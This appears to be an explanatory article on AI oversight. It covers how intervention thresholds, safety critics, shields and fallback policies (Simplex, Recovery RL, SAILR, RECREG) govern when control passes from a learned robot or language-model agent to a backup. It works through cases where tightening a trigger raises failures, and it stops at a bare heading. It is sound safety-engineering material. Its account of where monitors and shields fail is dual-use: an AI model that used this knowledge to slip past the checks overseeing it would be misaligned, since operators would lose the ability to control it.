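# Can tightening intervention thresholds make an AI's fallback behaviour less safe?

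## How triggers, thresholds and fallback policies work

Many AI systems that act in the world have an overseer, which can be a person, a rule or another model. When the danger passes a set level, the overseer takes control away from the AI and hands it to a fallback, such as a simpler controller or a human. Control engineers call one form of this the Simplex architecture. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it as an unverified high-performance controller running alongside a simple backup that engineers can verify, with control switching to the backup when the system nears an unsafe region. Researchers now use versions of this arrangement for robots learning to walk, surgical robot arms and language models that carry out long tasks.

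Whoever sets the intervention threshold also determines which situations the fallback policy has to handle. Intervening earlier could therefore make a given system fail more often or less often, although people usually assume that a more cautious threshold improves safety and somewhat reduces performance.

### A robot that tilts too far

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, taught four-legged robots to move in awkward ways, such as placing the left and right feet almost in line. Their simulated robot was a Laikago, a 24 kg machine with twelve motorised joints. They used reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour actions that lead to higher rewards. A robot often falls while learning this way, and falls can break it.

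The robot's *state* at any instant is its height, its orientation, and how fast it is moving and turning. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The *task policy* performs the robot's task and normally has control. Here it chose actions such as stepping frequency and foot positions 125 times a second, and a lower-level controller turned those choices into motor torques.

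The *trigger* is a test that the overseer applies at every step. In the default version, it fired if the body dropped below 0.4 m or rose above 0.55 m, if roll or pitch exceeded 0.26 radians (about 15 degrees), or if sideways speed or roll rate exceeded 0.5. Each of those numbers is a *threshold*. Yang and colleagues counted a fall only when the body sank below 0.1 m. The further the trigger is from that point, the more room the backup has to prevent a fall.

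Suppose the task policy tries a narrow stance and the robot rolls to 0.27 radians. The trigger fires and the *fallback policy* takes over. In simulation, this was a second learned policy that the researchers had already trained to stand still at a height of 0.45 m under random disturbances. The *handover state* is the robot's state at the moment of the switch, including its tilt, narrow stance, speed and whichever leg is in the air. The fallback policy starts from this state.

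A separate rule is needed for returning control to the task policy. If it regained control as soon as the tilt dropped to 0.25, the two policies might switch back and forth repeatedly. Yang and colleagues therefore used an approximate model of the robot's physics to predict how the robot would move under the task policy, and kept the fallback in control until the predicted motion stayed clear of the trigger for ten steps, about a sixth of a second. They also subtracted one unit from the task policy's reward for each step under the fallback, so that training favoured staying away from the trigger.

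The handover itself can cause falls. The robot fell in 2.46% of training runs on the catwalk task but in 9.50% on pacing, a gait in which the legs on one side move together. Yang and colleagues attribute the pacing falls to the fallback's different gait, because the sudden change made the robot wobble.

The *handover distribution* is how often each handover state occurs under a given threshold and task policy. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) logged every state at which their trigger fired during training runs on simulated robots, then replayed the recovery controller from each one. On a four-legged body called Ant, the controller avoided a fall from 91.3% of the states that their full method produced. The figure was 70.4% for a variant without the term that makes the task policy imitate successful recoveries. The recovery controller and the trigger schedule were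 the same in both cases. These figures come from one run per variant, and many of the robots would have stayed up unaided, so they don't measure how many falls the controller prevented. They still suggest that a fallback has no single reliability. Its *catch rate*, the share of handover states from which it restores safety, depends on both the fallback and the handover distribution.

### A trigger built from estimated risk

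A handwritten list of limits works when a designer knows what near-failure looks like. For a robot arm steering around obstacles by camera, nobody can write the list. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, replaced it with a *safety critic*, a learned function that takes a state and a proposed action and estimates the chance of a future violation, such as a collision:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t'-t}\,c_{t'}\Big]$$

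Here $c$ is 1 in a violating state and 0 otherwise, and an episode ends at its first violation. The discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, between 0 and 1, makes later violations count for less. When it equals 1, the formula gives the probability that a violation ever happens.

The switch is then one comparison against a risk limit $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t^{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}\\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

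The task policy proposes an action and the critic scores it. If the score is within the limit, the robot executes the action; if not, the recovery policy chooses another. With a limit of 0.2, the robot doesn't execute an action scored at 0.25. If the limit is lowered to 0.1, the recovery policy also replaces every action scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Thananjeyan and colleagues call the two rules together a composite policy.

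The critic learns from what the composite policy does, not from the task policy alone, so its risk estimate already reflects what the fallback tends to do after a switch. An accurate critic would therefore show high risk where the fallback is weak. The recovery policy learns to choose actions with a low critic score. This avoids the need for a second critic, but an error in the critic can put the trigger in the wrong place and misdirect the fallback at the same spot. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspected a similar problem when a recovery policy that planned ahead with a model of the environment did much better on object-handling tasks than one that simply followed the critic.

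### What can take over

Hand-designed controllers have no training data to stray from, but they still work only within a certain region of states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the *recoverable* states as those from which the backup can keep the system recoverable at every later moment. Its proof doesn't cover states outside that region. Some engineering approaches don't require such a proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that verifies the backup, the monitor and the switch in advance, and another that assumes nothing about the backup and instead computes safe trajectories during operation, so that the system can always revert to the latest one. On their physical robot, Yang and colleagues found that a model-based planning controller worked better as the fallback than their learned policy did. They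 guessed that the controller carried over less error from simulation because it had fewer adjustable parameters.

**Learned recovery policies** do have training data, which exposes them to *covariate shift*, a difference between the states a policy trained on and the states it meets in use. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that when a policy learns by copying an expert, its own small errors carry it into states the expert rarely showed, where it makes more errors. A fallback can end up in unfamiliar states without making any error itself, because another policy brings the system there before handing over control.

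*SafeExplorer* shows how the states a fallback policy trains on can differ from those in which it takes over. For a simulated Go1 quadruped, each training episode began with random joint angles, a body height between 0.22 and 0.45 m, roll and pitch within 18 degrees of level, and velocities close to zero. But if the fallback takes over in mid-stride, the robot is already moving. It may also be face down, a position that Daneshmand and colleagues acknowledge the training states excluded.

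Some evidence suggests that a fallback policy works much better when it is trained on the kinds of states in which it will take over. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to take over when a humanoid robot is about to fall and limit the damage. Training began from random poses near the robot's default stance, then moved on to falling states taken from walking-controller failures that the fall predictor had flagged. In simulated falls, the rate of contacts with protected parts such as the head and hands was 43% after the first stage alone and 0.7% after both. The second stage also used a more detailed collision model, and the test falls came from the same procedure as that stage's training states, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of realistic starting states. Even so, a drop this large is hard to attribute to the collision model.

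The fallback can also be a person. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor where a recovery policy is hard to learn. People rely on practice rather than a training set, and a supervisor who was looking elsewhere a second before being called also starts from a poor position.

With language models, the fallback is often **a retry by the same model**. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a small critic model monitored an agent and intervened when it estimated the probability of failure at more than 0.6. One version undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. The other let the action stand and added a warning. In both, the fallback is the same task policy working from a changed context, which can be unlike its training data. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), inserting corrections into a model's text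 as it wrote reduced false statements overall but pushed the model "slightly off distribution with each intervention". In rare cases, the detector in an earlier version fired again right after a correction, and the resulting loop derailed the text.

**Stopping** requires no policy or data, but it is a poor default for a robot that is already falling. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) found that cutting all motor torque produced the highest accelerations and joint forces of the responses compared.

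### Which way is tighter

*Tightening* means changing a threshold so that the trigger fires earlier or on weaker evidence. Depending on the system, this can mean raising or lowering the number. In Recovery RL, a lower risk limit is tighter. Daneshmand and colleagues measure how far the robot's height and tilt are from an upright pose and permit everything within a radius, so a smaller radius is tighter. For the critic that watches a language-model agent, lowering the alarm threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 tightens it. With a Simplex backup, the designer sets a safety margin inside the recoverable region, and a larger margin makes the switch happen earlier.

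The wording is as unreliable as the signs. Yang and colleagues call the same change to their trigger "stricter" in their text and "looser" in a figure caption, presumably because a stricter trigger contains more states.

### The case for stepping in early

A fallback needs time to work. This is clearest in the Simplex setting, where a common method shrinks the recoverable region by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long the system waits between checks. Switching at the edge of the smaller region ensures that the system cannot leave the larger one undetected. If the backup's guarantee covers the whole recoverable region, switching earlier reduces performance but not safety, as is usually assumed.

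In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) predicted when Digit, a 1.6 m two-legged robot, would fall after being pushed while standing. They aimed for at least 0.2 seconds of warning before a fall. In simulation, they averaged 1.17 seconds with no false alarms, and switching to the manufacturer's controller prevented 97% of the falls. These results strongly support early intervention, though the pushes resembled those in the predictor's training data, and standing is easier than walking.

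*Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots* (2023) notes that earlier warning usually brings more false alarms, and that how much warning is enough depends on the robot and its recovery method. In *SafeFall*, the increase in false alarms looked small. When the predictor was trained to treat only the last 0.1 seconds before impact as falling, it gave 0.29 seconds of warning and misclassified 0.04% of stable states. With a 0.4-second window, it gave 0.70 seconds of warning and misclassified 0.16%. But the predictor runs 50 times a second, so 0.16% is one false reading every twelve or thirteen seconds if the errors are evenly spread. The errors probably cluster, and the test walks included many deliberate disturbances, so false readings should be rarer in ordinary walking. Meng and colleagues saw no false alarms when they gave the physical robot controlled pushes. Each false alarm still matters, because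 this fallback puts the robot into a controlled fall and may bring down one that would have stayed up. A *disruption* is an episode that would have succeeded without the intervention but fails because of it.

Tighter thresholds can also reduce falls during learning. Yang and colleagues cut their limits on sideways speed and roll rate from 0.5 to 0.375 and then to 0.25, and average falls on the catwalk task dropped from 335 to 313 to 275. This is the expected direction, but the evidence is weak because the spread between runs was as large as ±234. The drawbacks were clearer. The fallback stepped in about twice as often at the tightest setting as at the loosest, and the reward fell by more than half.

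A tighter trigger also has a logical advantage. On any given course of events, a lower risk limit catches everything a higher one would have caught, and no later. But it cannot improve the fallback's response. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already active when the remaining violations occurred. Triggering it earlier would have helped if it had too little time to act, but might have made no difference if it wasn't good enough at recovering.

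### A fixed fallback, or one still learning

Tightening around finished policies is a different act from tightening while they learn, and the evidence for one does not settle the other.

When both policies in a deployed system are fixed, lowering the risk limit changes the handover distribution, how long the fallback is in control, and how many sound episodes are interrupted. It doesn't change how well the fallback performs in any given state. Whether failures rise or fall depends on how many dangers the new limit catches in time and how many failures it causes. Engineers can measure both without changing either policy.

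During training, the threshold also determines which situations each policy practises. If the fallback takes over at the first wobble, the task policy gets little experience of wobbling. The task policy may also learn to avoid the trigger altogether. On the physical robot, Yang and colleagues saw fallback use on an energy-saving gait drop from 20% of steps to almost none. Whether the fallback keeps learning varies from system to system. Recovery RL keeps updating its recovery policy on new experience, so that policy may learn to handle the states in which a tighter limit activates it. The recovery policies of Yang and colleagues and of Daneshmand and colleagues stay frozen while the task policy changes. Daneshmand and colleagues also loosen the threshold during training, starting with a very small permitted region and gradually widening it.

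## How the threshold changes the failure rate

An episode under an overseer can fail in two ways. The trigger may never fire, in which case the task policy fails by itself, or it may fire and the fallback policy fails after taking over. Suppose that neither policy is still learning and that the fallback, once it has control, keeps it until the episode ends. The failure rate at threshold $\tau$ is then

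$$F(\tau)=P(\text{failure with no trigger})+P(\text{trigger})\times\bar f(\tau)$$

Here $\bar f(\tau)$ is the fallback's failure probability averaged over the handover distribution at $\tau$, or one minus the fallback's catch rate. The formula separates *missed failures*, which happen without a trigger, from *fallback failures*, which happen after a handover.

Tightening the threshold can only reduce missed failures, but it makes handovers more common. It can raise or lower $\bar f$, because the threshold determines which states are included in that average.

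The balance between the two kinds of failure varies a lot between tasks, as Thananjeyan and colleagues found with Recovery RL. When a simulated arm had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours, the recovery policy was in control for 95% of violations in one version of the task and 98% in another. It was in control for none of them when a physical surgical robot had to steer around obstacles by camera. A lower risk limit might have helped the surgical robot, since the recovery policy was never active when it hit something. The simulated arm had few missed failures to prevent, although some of its fallback failures may have happened because the switch came too late.

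### A thousand episodes

An invented example shows how tightening the threshold can backfire. A walking robot runs 1,000 episodes with no trigger for its fallback. It gets into serious danger in 50 of them and falls in 90% of those. It wobbles in another 200 and falls in 5% of those. In the other 750 it walks calmly and never falls. In total, it falls in 45 + 10 = 55 episodes.

A loose trigger fires only in the 50 dangerous episodes. The fallback fails in 10% of them, so 5 end in a fall. The 10 falls among the wobbling episodes still happen, for a total of 15.

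A tight trigger fires in all 250 troubled episodes, and in the dangerous ones it fires earlier than the loose trigger. Suppose the fallback was trained mostly on robots that were already toppling, and works less well on one that is still walking. It now fails in 20% of the dangerous episodes and 15% of the wobbling ones, which makes 10 + 30 = 40 falls. If engineers retrain the fallback until it fails in only 2% of all 250 episodes, the tight trigger results in 5 falls.

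| Falls among | No trigger | Loose trigger | Tight trigger | Tight trigger, retrained fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dangerous episodes | 45 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 200 wobbling episodes | 10 | 10 | 30 | 4 |
| 750 calm episodes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 55 | 15 | 40 | 5 |

The tight trigger misses nothing but still produces almost three times as many falls as the loose one. A team that compared the tight trigger only with having no overseer would see falls drop from 55 to 40 and might never find out that a looser setting was better.

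With the retrained fallback, the ranking reverses and the tight trigger leads to fewer falls. It leads to 5 in total, while the loose trigger would leave the 10 falls among the wobbling episodes even if the fallback never failed. Daneshmand and colleagues found that, on a simulated two-legged walker, changing only the recovery controller could turn a large drop in falls into a rise.

Going from the loose trigger to the tight one adds 25 falls. Twenty come from the 200 newly intercepted episodes, where the fallback's failure rate is 15%, compared with 5% for the task policy. The other five come from the 50 episodes that the loose trigger already caught, where the fallback now takes over sooner and fails 20% of the time instead of 10%.

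Of the 200 wobbling robots newly intercepted, 190 would have stayed up without help. If the fallback's 15% failure rate applies equally to all 200, it causes 28 or 29 falls and prevents 8 or 9. Vasudev and colleagues weigh disruptions against recoveries in much the same way for language-model agents.

In the episodes that both triggers catch, earlier interception often helps because it gives the fallback more time. In Recovery RL, an accurate critic scores a collision that is certain in $k$ steps at $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}$. On one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ of 0.65 and a risk limit of 0.2, so the trigger would fire three steps before a certain collision. Halving the limit to 0.1 would make it fire five steps before. The two extra steps would help a lot if the fallback only has to brake, but much less if it steers badly however early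 it starts.

### Acting now or waiting

In the example, the loose trigger left 15 falls. The tight trigger can beat that only if the fallback fails on fewer than 15 (6%) of the 250 episodes it receives. On average, the fallback fails on 16%.

The 6% is the failure rate that those 250 episodes would have had under the loose trigger: 5% for the wobbling ones and 10% for the dangerous ones. The same comparison works for any loose threshold $\tau$ and tighter threshold $\tau'$:

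$$F(\tau')-F(\tau)=P(\text{trigger at }\tau')\times\mathbb{E}\big[f(s)-w(s)\big]$$

A system with a tight trigger and one with a loose trigger behave identically until the tight trigger fires, so any difference in failures must come from what happens afterwards. When the tight trigger hands over control in state $s$, the fallback fails with probability $f(s)$. If the overseer had waited, with the task policy still in control and the loose trigger active, the probability of failure would have been $w(s)$. Tightening reduces failures when $f(s)$ is lower than $w(s)$ on average over the handover states under the tight trigger.

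Handing over at a tighter threshold should be compared with waiting for the looser one, not with letting the task policy run unaided. Suppose the critic gives the task policy's true chance of failing unaided, and in some episodes that chance has just reached 10%. In half of these episodes, it then falls to zero without intervention. In the other half, it rises to 20%, where the looser threshold triggers a handover. Suppose also that the fallback fails 5% of the time whenever it takes over. Handing over at 10% gives a failure rate of 5%, half the task policy's unaided rate. But waiting until 20% gives a failure rate of 2.5%, because the fallback takes over in only half the episodes.

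Tightening the threshold therefore needs more justification than a risky task policy. One possibility is that the fallback works better with more time. If it failed on only 2% of the episodes it received at the 10% mark, acting early would be safer. Another is that danger sometimes arrives too suddenly for the loose trigger. If those episodes went straight from 10% to either safety or failure, waiting would let the full 10% fail. Both conditions are common in robots, which is why early intervention so often looks right there, and why Prabhakaran and colleagues put so much effort into gaining fractions of a second for Digit. Where neither holds, a tighter threshold mainly gives the fallback more chances to fail.

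### When the overseer hands control back

In many systems, the fallback gives up control before the run ends. In Recovery RL, the task policy gets control back as soon as it proposes an action within the risk limit. The formula still works if $f(s)$ covers everything after the first handover, including the task policy's return and any later interventions. But $f(s)$ then depends on the threshold as well as the state, so engineers can't measure it once and reuse it for every threshold.

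A fallback that can survive two difficult seconds but walks poorly for a minute does less damage if it hands control back quickly. But handing control back can lead to more interventions, and each one is another chance to fail. If a fallback fails on 2% of takeovers and a tight threshold triggers it ten times in one episode, the chance of at least one failure is about 18%, assuming the takeovers are independent. In Recovery RL, the same limit determines when the recovery policy starts and stops, so lowering it makes the policy take over more readily and stay in control for longer.

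Something similar happens when the fallback is a person with other work to do. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) tested an AI system that repairs faults in backend software and passes more of its actions to people as the threshold on a "rollback-confidence" score goes up. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm rate from 12% to below 2%, but it also raised the rate of human intervention from 5% to 80%. Most of the reduction in harm had occurred by 0.55, where the harm rate was below 4% and the rate of human intervention was 28%.

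The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Over the same range, the share of faults from which the service recovered fell from 94% to 65%, because more actions went to people. If every unrecovered service counts as a failure, tightening raised the failure rate from 6% to 35%. That measure is probably too harsh, because the people may well have fixed many of those services later.

A large rise in human intervention can make the fallback worse. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models an automated system that sends its riskier cases to a queue of human reviewers. When the automated system becomes less reliable, there is more reason to send cases to people, but the cases already waiting make each place in the queue more valuable, which is a reason to send fewer. The best threshold can therefore move in either direction, and it moves towards more escalation only if the added risk of the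 automated decisions outweighs the added crowding. In the formula, the fallback's failure probability rises with the number of handovers, so an estimate made with a short queue will be too low for a tight threshold.

### Pushing the risk limit to zero

If the threshold is so loose that the trigger never fires, the system is exactly as safe as the task policy. The strictest threshold is a risk limit of zero. Recovery RL's critic estimates risk with a sigmoid, whose output is strictly between 0 and 1, so apart from rounding, every action the task policy proposes exceeds that limit. The fallback therefore controls the system from the first step onward.

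The system is then only as safe as the fallback running alone from the start. In the worked example, the fallback would also handle the 750 calm episodes. If it failed on 8% of all 1,000 episodes, there would be 80 falls, more than the 55 with no overseer. A fallback that stood still and failed on 0.1% would fall once but do no useful work. The belief that tighter thresholds are safer probably comes in large part from fallbacks that rarely fail, such as a robot that stands still or a machine that switches off safely.

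Tightening the threshold can lower the failure rate across the whole range only if the fallback alone is at least as safe as every mixture of the two policies. Often some mixture is safer. For example, the task policy may be better at ordinary work and the fallback better in emergencies, in which case the failure rate is lowest somewhere between never using the fallback and always using it.

This extreme has a different effect when the overseer compares actions with one another. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) contrasts absolute and relative thresholds for shields, the runtime modules that block actions they judge unsafe. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and the best available action has a 75% chance of avoiding an unsafe state. An absolute threshold permits only actions with at least a 60% chance. A relative one permits actions with at least 60% of the best action's chance, which is 45%. The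 absolute threshold is stricter here, but raising it to 0.8 would rule out every action in that state, and the system would need another rule for what to do. A relative threshold always permits the safest action. At its strictest, it permits only the actions that the model rates as safest, and the task policy chooses among them, so the result depends on how accurate the model's ratings are.

### What SAILR guarantees

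Thananjeyan and colleagues argue informally, without proving a guarantee, that Recovery RL protects the robot if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the critic's score. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove a guarantee for a related method called SAILR, which trains a task policy with an overseer in place. Their guarantee also covers systems that hand control back.

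SAILR's trigger fires when

$$\bar A(s,a)=\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta$$

Here $\mu$ is the fallback. The critic's score $\bar Q(s,a)$ estimates the risk of taking action $a$ now and following the fallback from then on, and $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ estimates the risk of following the fallback from the start. The difference $\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu)$ is the action's *advantage*. A high advantage is bad here because it means the action adds risk. A lower $\eta$ is a tighter threshold.

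With $\eta=0.05$, if the fallback's risk is 0.30 and the proposed action's is 0.32, the difference is 0.02 and SAILR allows the action. A plain risk limit of 0.2 would block it. If the fallback's risk is 0.01 and the action's is 0.10, the difference is 0.09 and SAILR intervenes, while the plain limit would not. Wagener and colleagues prefer their rule because a plain limit keeps handing control to the fallback even where the fallback is useless. SAILR lets the task policy continue in those states because this adds little risk compared with switching to the fallback. Even at $\eta=0$, the task policy can act as long as its actions look no riskier than the fallback's.

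The guarantee needs a critic that doesn't underestimate the fallback's risk by much. Wagener and colleagues call the intervention rule *$\sigma$-admissible* if the critic's scores lie between 0 and the discount $\gamma$ and, for every safe state and every action,

$$\bar Q(s,a)+\sigma\ \ge\ c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\bar Q(s',\mu)\big]$$

The cost $c$ is 1 at the moment of failure and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is the risk that the critic's scores imply one step later. The condition therefore limits how far the score for an action can fall below the scores for the states it leads to. When $\sigma=0$, the critic may overestimate the fallback's risk but never underestimates it. In general, the fallback's true risk is at most $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$ above the critic's estimate.

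The proof follows the critic's estimate of the fallback's risk through the episode. If the task policy's action gets past the trigger, then

$$c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\bar Q(s',\mu)\big]\ \le\ \bar Q(s,a)+\sigma\ \le\ \bar Q(s,\mu)+\eta+\sigma$$

The left-hand inequality is admissibility, and the right-hand one holds because the trigger didn't fire. Each step by the task policy can therefore add at most $\eta+\sigma$ to the risk. A step by the fallback adds at most $\sigma$ on average. Later steps count for less because of the discount, and the weights $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The result is an upper bound on the risk of the shielded policy, meaning the task policy and fallback combined:

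$$\bar V^{\text{shielded}}(d_0)\ \le\ \bar Q(d_0,\mu)+\frac{\min\{\sigma+\eta,\ 2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $d_0$ is the distribution of start states, and $\bar V$ is a discounted probability of failure. With $\gamma=0.99$, a failure 100 steps into the episode counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

Tightening the threshold by lowering $\eta$ lowers this bound, but error in the critic can raise it by more. With $\gamma=0.99$, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies changes in $\eta$ and $\sigma$ by 100, so lowering $\eta$ by 0.001 takes 0.1 off the bound. Wagener and colleagues show that if a learned critic differs by up to 0.001 from an admissible one, $\sigma$ can grow by $(1+\gamma)\times0.001$, or 0.00199. This can add 0.199 to the bound, nearly twice the reduction from lowering $\eta$.

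Lowering $\eta$ while ignoring $\sigma$ reduces the calculated bound on the failure rate, but the actual rate may exceed that bound. In one of Wagener and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot with a mass of 1 had to stay between two walls, and the fallback braked until the robot stopped. The critic predicted the braking with a model that gave the robot a mass of 0.5, so the predicted stopping distance was about half the real one. Violations kept accumulating during training even though the threshold for this type of critic was already at $\eta=0$.

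A more pessimistic critic made violations far rarer, even with the wrong mass. Wagener and colleagues made the cost rise gradually as the robot approached a wall, instead of jumping to 1 at the wall, so the overseer in effect stepped in earlier. This is good evidence for early intervention where the fallback is simple and mainly needs room, as with braking.

### What the bound leaves open

The actual failure rate can be lower than its upper bound, so a critic error that raises the bound by 0.199 may not change the failure rate at all. In the SAILR experiments, Wagener and colleagues used $\eta=0.08$ with a neural-network critic on the walled robot, and $\eta=0.2$ with a planning fallback on half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, both at $\gamma=0.99$. Even with a perfect critic, these settings give upper bounds on risk of at least 8 and 20, although no probability can exceed 1. SAILR still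 had far fewer violations during training than the other methods they tried.

The proof contains a sharper bound that never goes above 1. If the critic is perfect and the fallback has no risk from the start, this bound is $\eta/(1-\gamma+\eta)$. It gives 0.89 and 0.95 for the two experiments, which is still far too loose to explain the good results. The critic's accuracy also matters in the sharper bound. Lowering $\eta$ from 0.003 to 0.002 reduces the bound from 0.23 to 0.17, but a critic error of 0.001 can then raise it to 0.29.

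The bound guarantees only that the shielded policy is not much worse than the *fallback* running from the start state, not that it is better than the *task policy* running unaided. If the task policy fails in 1% of episodes and the fallback in 5%, an overseer could raise the failure rate from 1% to 5% without violating the bound.

This can happen even with a perfect critic, because the critic scores each action as if the fallback will take over afterwards. For example, suppose a robot needs two moves to cross a gap, without discounting. If the fallback takes over at the start, it fails 5% of the time. The task policy proposes a step onto a narrow ledge, from which the fallback would fail 8% of the time but the task policy only 1%. The step's advantage is 0.03, the difference between the fallback's two failure rates. With $\eta=0.04$, the overseer permits the step and the task policy finishes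 the crossing, so the failure rate is 1%. With $\eta=0.02$, the overseer blocks the step and the fallback does the crossing, so the failure rate rises to 5%, even though the bound on it falls from 13% to 9%.

Wagener and colleagues also prove a result for the trained task policy once the overseer is gone. It has the same safety bound plus a term $\varepsilon$, which measures how far training fell short of the best possible policy in a modified task where any intervention ends the episode with a penalty. The policy's reward can fall short of a comparison policy's by up to

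$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P_{\mathcal G}(\pi^*)+\varepsilon$$

where $P_{\mathcal G}(\pi^*)$ is the discounted probability that the overseer would have interrupted the comparison policy $\pi^*$. For a given critic and fallback, a tighter threshold can only raise that probability. So the theory puts a price on tightening, though mostly in performance.

A task policy can be unsafe even if it commits no violations while the overseer is present. In one half-cheetah test, a simple rule stopped the robot whenever a model predicted that part of its body would leave a permitted height range on the next step. There were no violations during training, but when Wagener and colleagues removed the overseer, the policy was consistently unsafe. They think this happened because in some states every available action would have triggered the rule, so the policy couldn't learn from the penalty which action to prefer.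 With a fallback that planned 16 steps ahead, the trained policies were safe without the overseer.

### Small risks add up

SAILR's bound includes a factor of 100 because a risk that looks negligible at one step can matter when it is repeated over a long episode. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that block an action if it is riskier than the safest available one by more than a set factor. The paper shows that such a shield guarantees no particular level of overall safety, because two actions can each pass the test and together exceed the total risk the designer was willing to accept.

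They also prove that no shield can keep the total risk within a limit and still leave every safe policy alone. Suppose the limit is 50%, and a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms fails half the time, which is just within the limit. A policy that takes it in both always fails. When the agent is about to take the fatal action in one room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. If the shield permits the fatal action in both rooms, the policy that takes it in both still always fails. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit. A shield that guarantees the limit must therefore make some unnecessary interventions, even with a perfect model of the world.

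One remedy is to give the whole episode a risk budget. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) sets out conditions under which a limit on each step also limits the risk of the whole episode. The fallback must be safe enough from the start state, the critic must score the fallback itself, and the step limits must add up to no more than the budget. Whenever the task policy acts, the check ensures that the fallback's remaining risk is below that step's limit, so the action can't add more risk than the limit. The total risk is then at most the fallback's risk from the start plus the sum of the limits. For a budget of 1% over 100 steps, an even split allows 0.01% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli find that an even split is usually too cautious, and suggest deducting only each step's immediate risk from the remaining budget.

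Recovery RL meets neither of the last two conditions, because it uses the same limit at every step and its critic evaluates the mixture of task policy and fallback. Goodall and Belardinelli object that such a critic can rate an action as dangerous when a good fallback could still recover from it, which causes unnecessary interventions.

The method's developers tested it in four small simulated worlds where the overseer knew exactly how the world worked. The targets for the probability of staying safe ranged from 95% to 99%. The method beat the target in three worlds and came within the margin of error in the fourth, where it reached 95.1% against a target of 96%. This suggests that strict limits work when the overseer has an exact model of the world. Few real robots have such a model, and the method sometimes missed its target in larger test worlds, where it had to learn from experience.

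### When tightening cannot hurt

Guarantees like those of SAILR and *RECREG* cap the risk of failure, but tightening the threshold can still make the system less safe, as the robot crossing the gap shows. To ensure that tightening doesn't raise the risk in any kind of episode, the fallback must be no more likely to fail than the system would be if the overseer waited, or $f(s)\le w(s)$, at every state where the tighter trigger hands over. If this holds only on average, total failures still don't rise, but some kinds of episode may fail more often.

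In a few situations, engineers can be confident of this without testing every state. The simplest is when the fallback never fails from any state it might receive, as with a verified Simplex backup inside its recoverable region.

Tightening also does no harm when the fallback is the safest policy possible from every state. Such a fallback may still fail sometimes, but by definition waiting to intervene can't be safer. This holds even if the critic is poor and the trigger fires at the wrong moments. *RECREG* trains its fallback towards this ideal, and Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the method converges in worlds small enough to list every state and action in a table. For a legged robot or a language-model agent, nobody can currently show that a fallback is the safest one possible.

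A more realistic version has two requirements. In the episodes that the looser trigger already catches, an earlier handover must not make the fallback more likely to fail. In the episodes that only the tighter trigger catches, the fallback must be at least as safe as the task policy left alone. A braking system on a slow vehicle could plausibly meet both, but the first fallback in the worked example met neither.

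All of this assumes that both policies stay the same when the threshold changes, that the fallback doesn't get worse as handovers become more common, and that it keeps control once it takes over. If the overseer hands control back, even the safest possible fallback isn't enough, because it might steer the system to a state that is safe as long as the fallback stays in charge but that the task policy handles badly.

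In a simulator, engineers can test the condition directly. They can record each state at which the tighter trigger fires, then run the episode from that state many times, half with the fallback in control and half with the task policy under the looser trigger. If they tested only episodes that fail under the looser trigger, they would count the failures that the tighter trigger prevents but miss those it causes.

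## How errors grow when a fallback takes over in unfamiliar states

A tighter threshold can raise $f(s)$, the fallback's chance of failing from the state $s$ it receives, even if that state looks less dangerous than those it received under the looser threshold. The main reason is covariate shift, which means that the fallback receives states unlike those it was trained on. In these unfamiliar states, one bad choice often leads to another, which researchers call *compounding error*.

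Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning algorithm that played almost perfectly. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The copy often got stuck right against obstacles because it had no examples of what to do there. Extra demonstrations didn't help, since the planner never got stuck. A program that learned to steer a racing kart from a human driver also kept falling off the track, however many laps it trained on, because most of the laps were alike and showed little about recovering from mistakes.

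Standing next to an obstacle isn't especially dangerous, and programs that practised there learned to get out. The copy failed because the position was unfamiliar. A fallback that takes over in an unfamiliar state can have the same trouble from its first step.

### The quadratic bound

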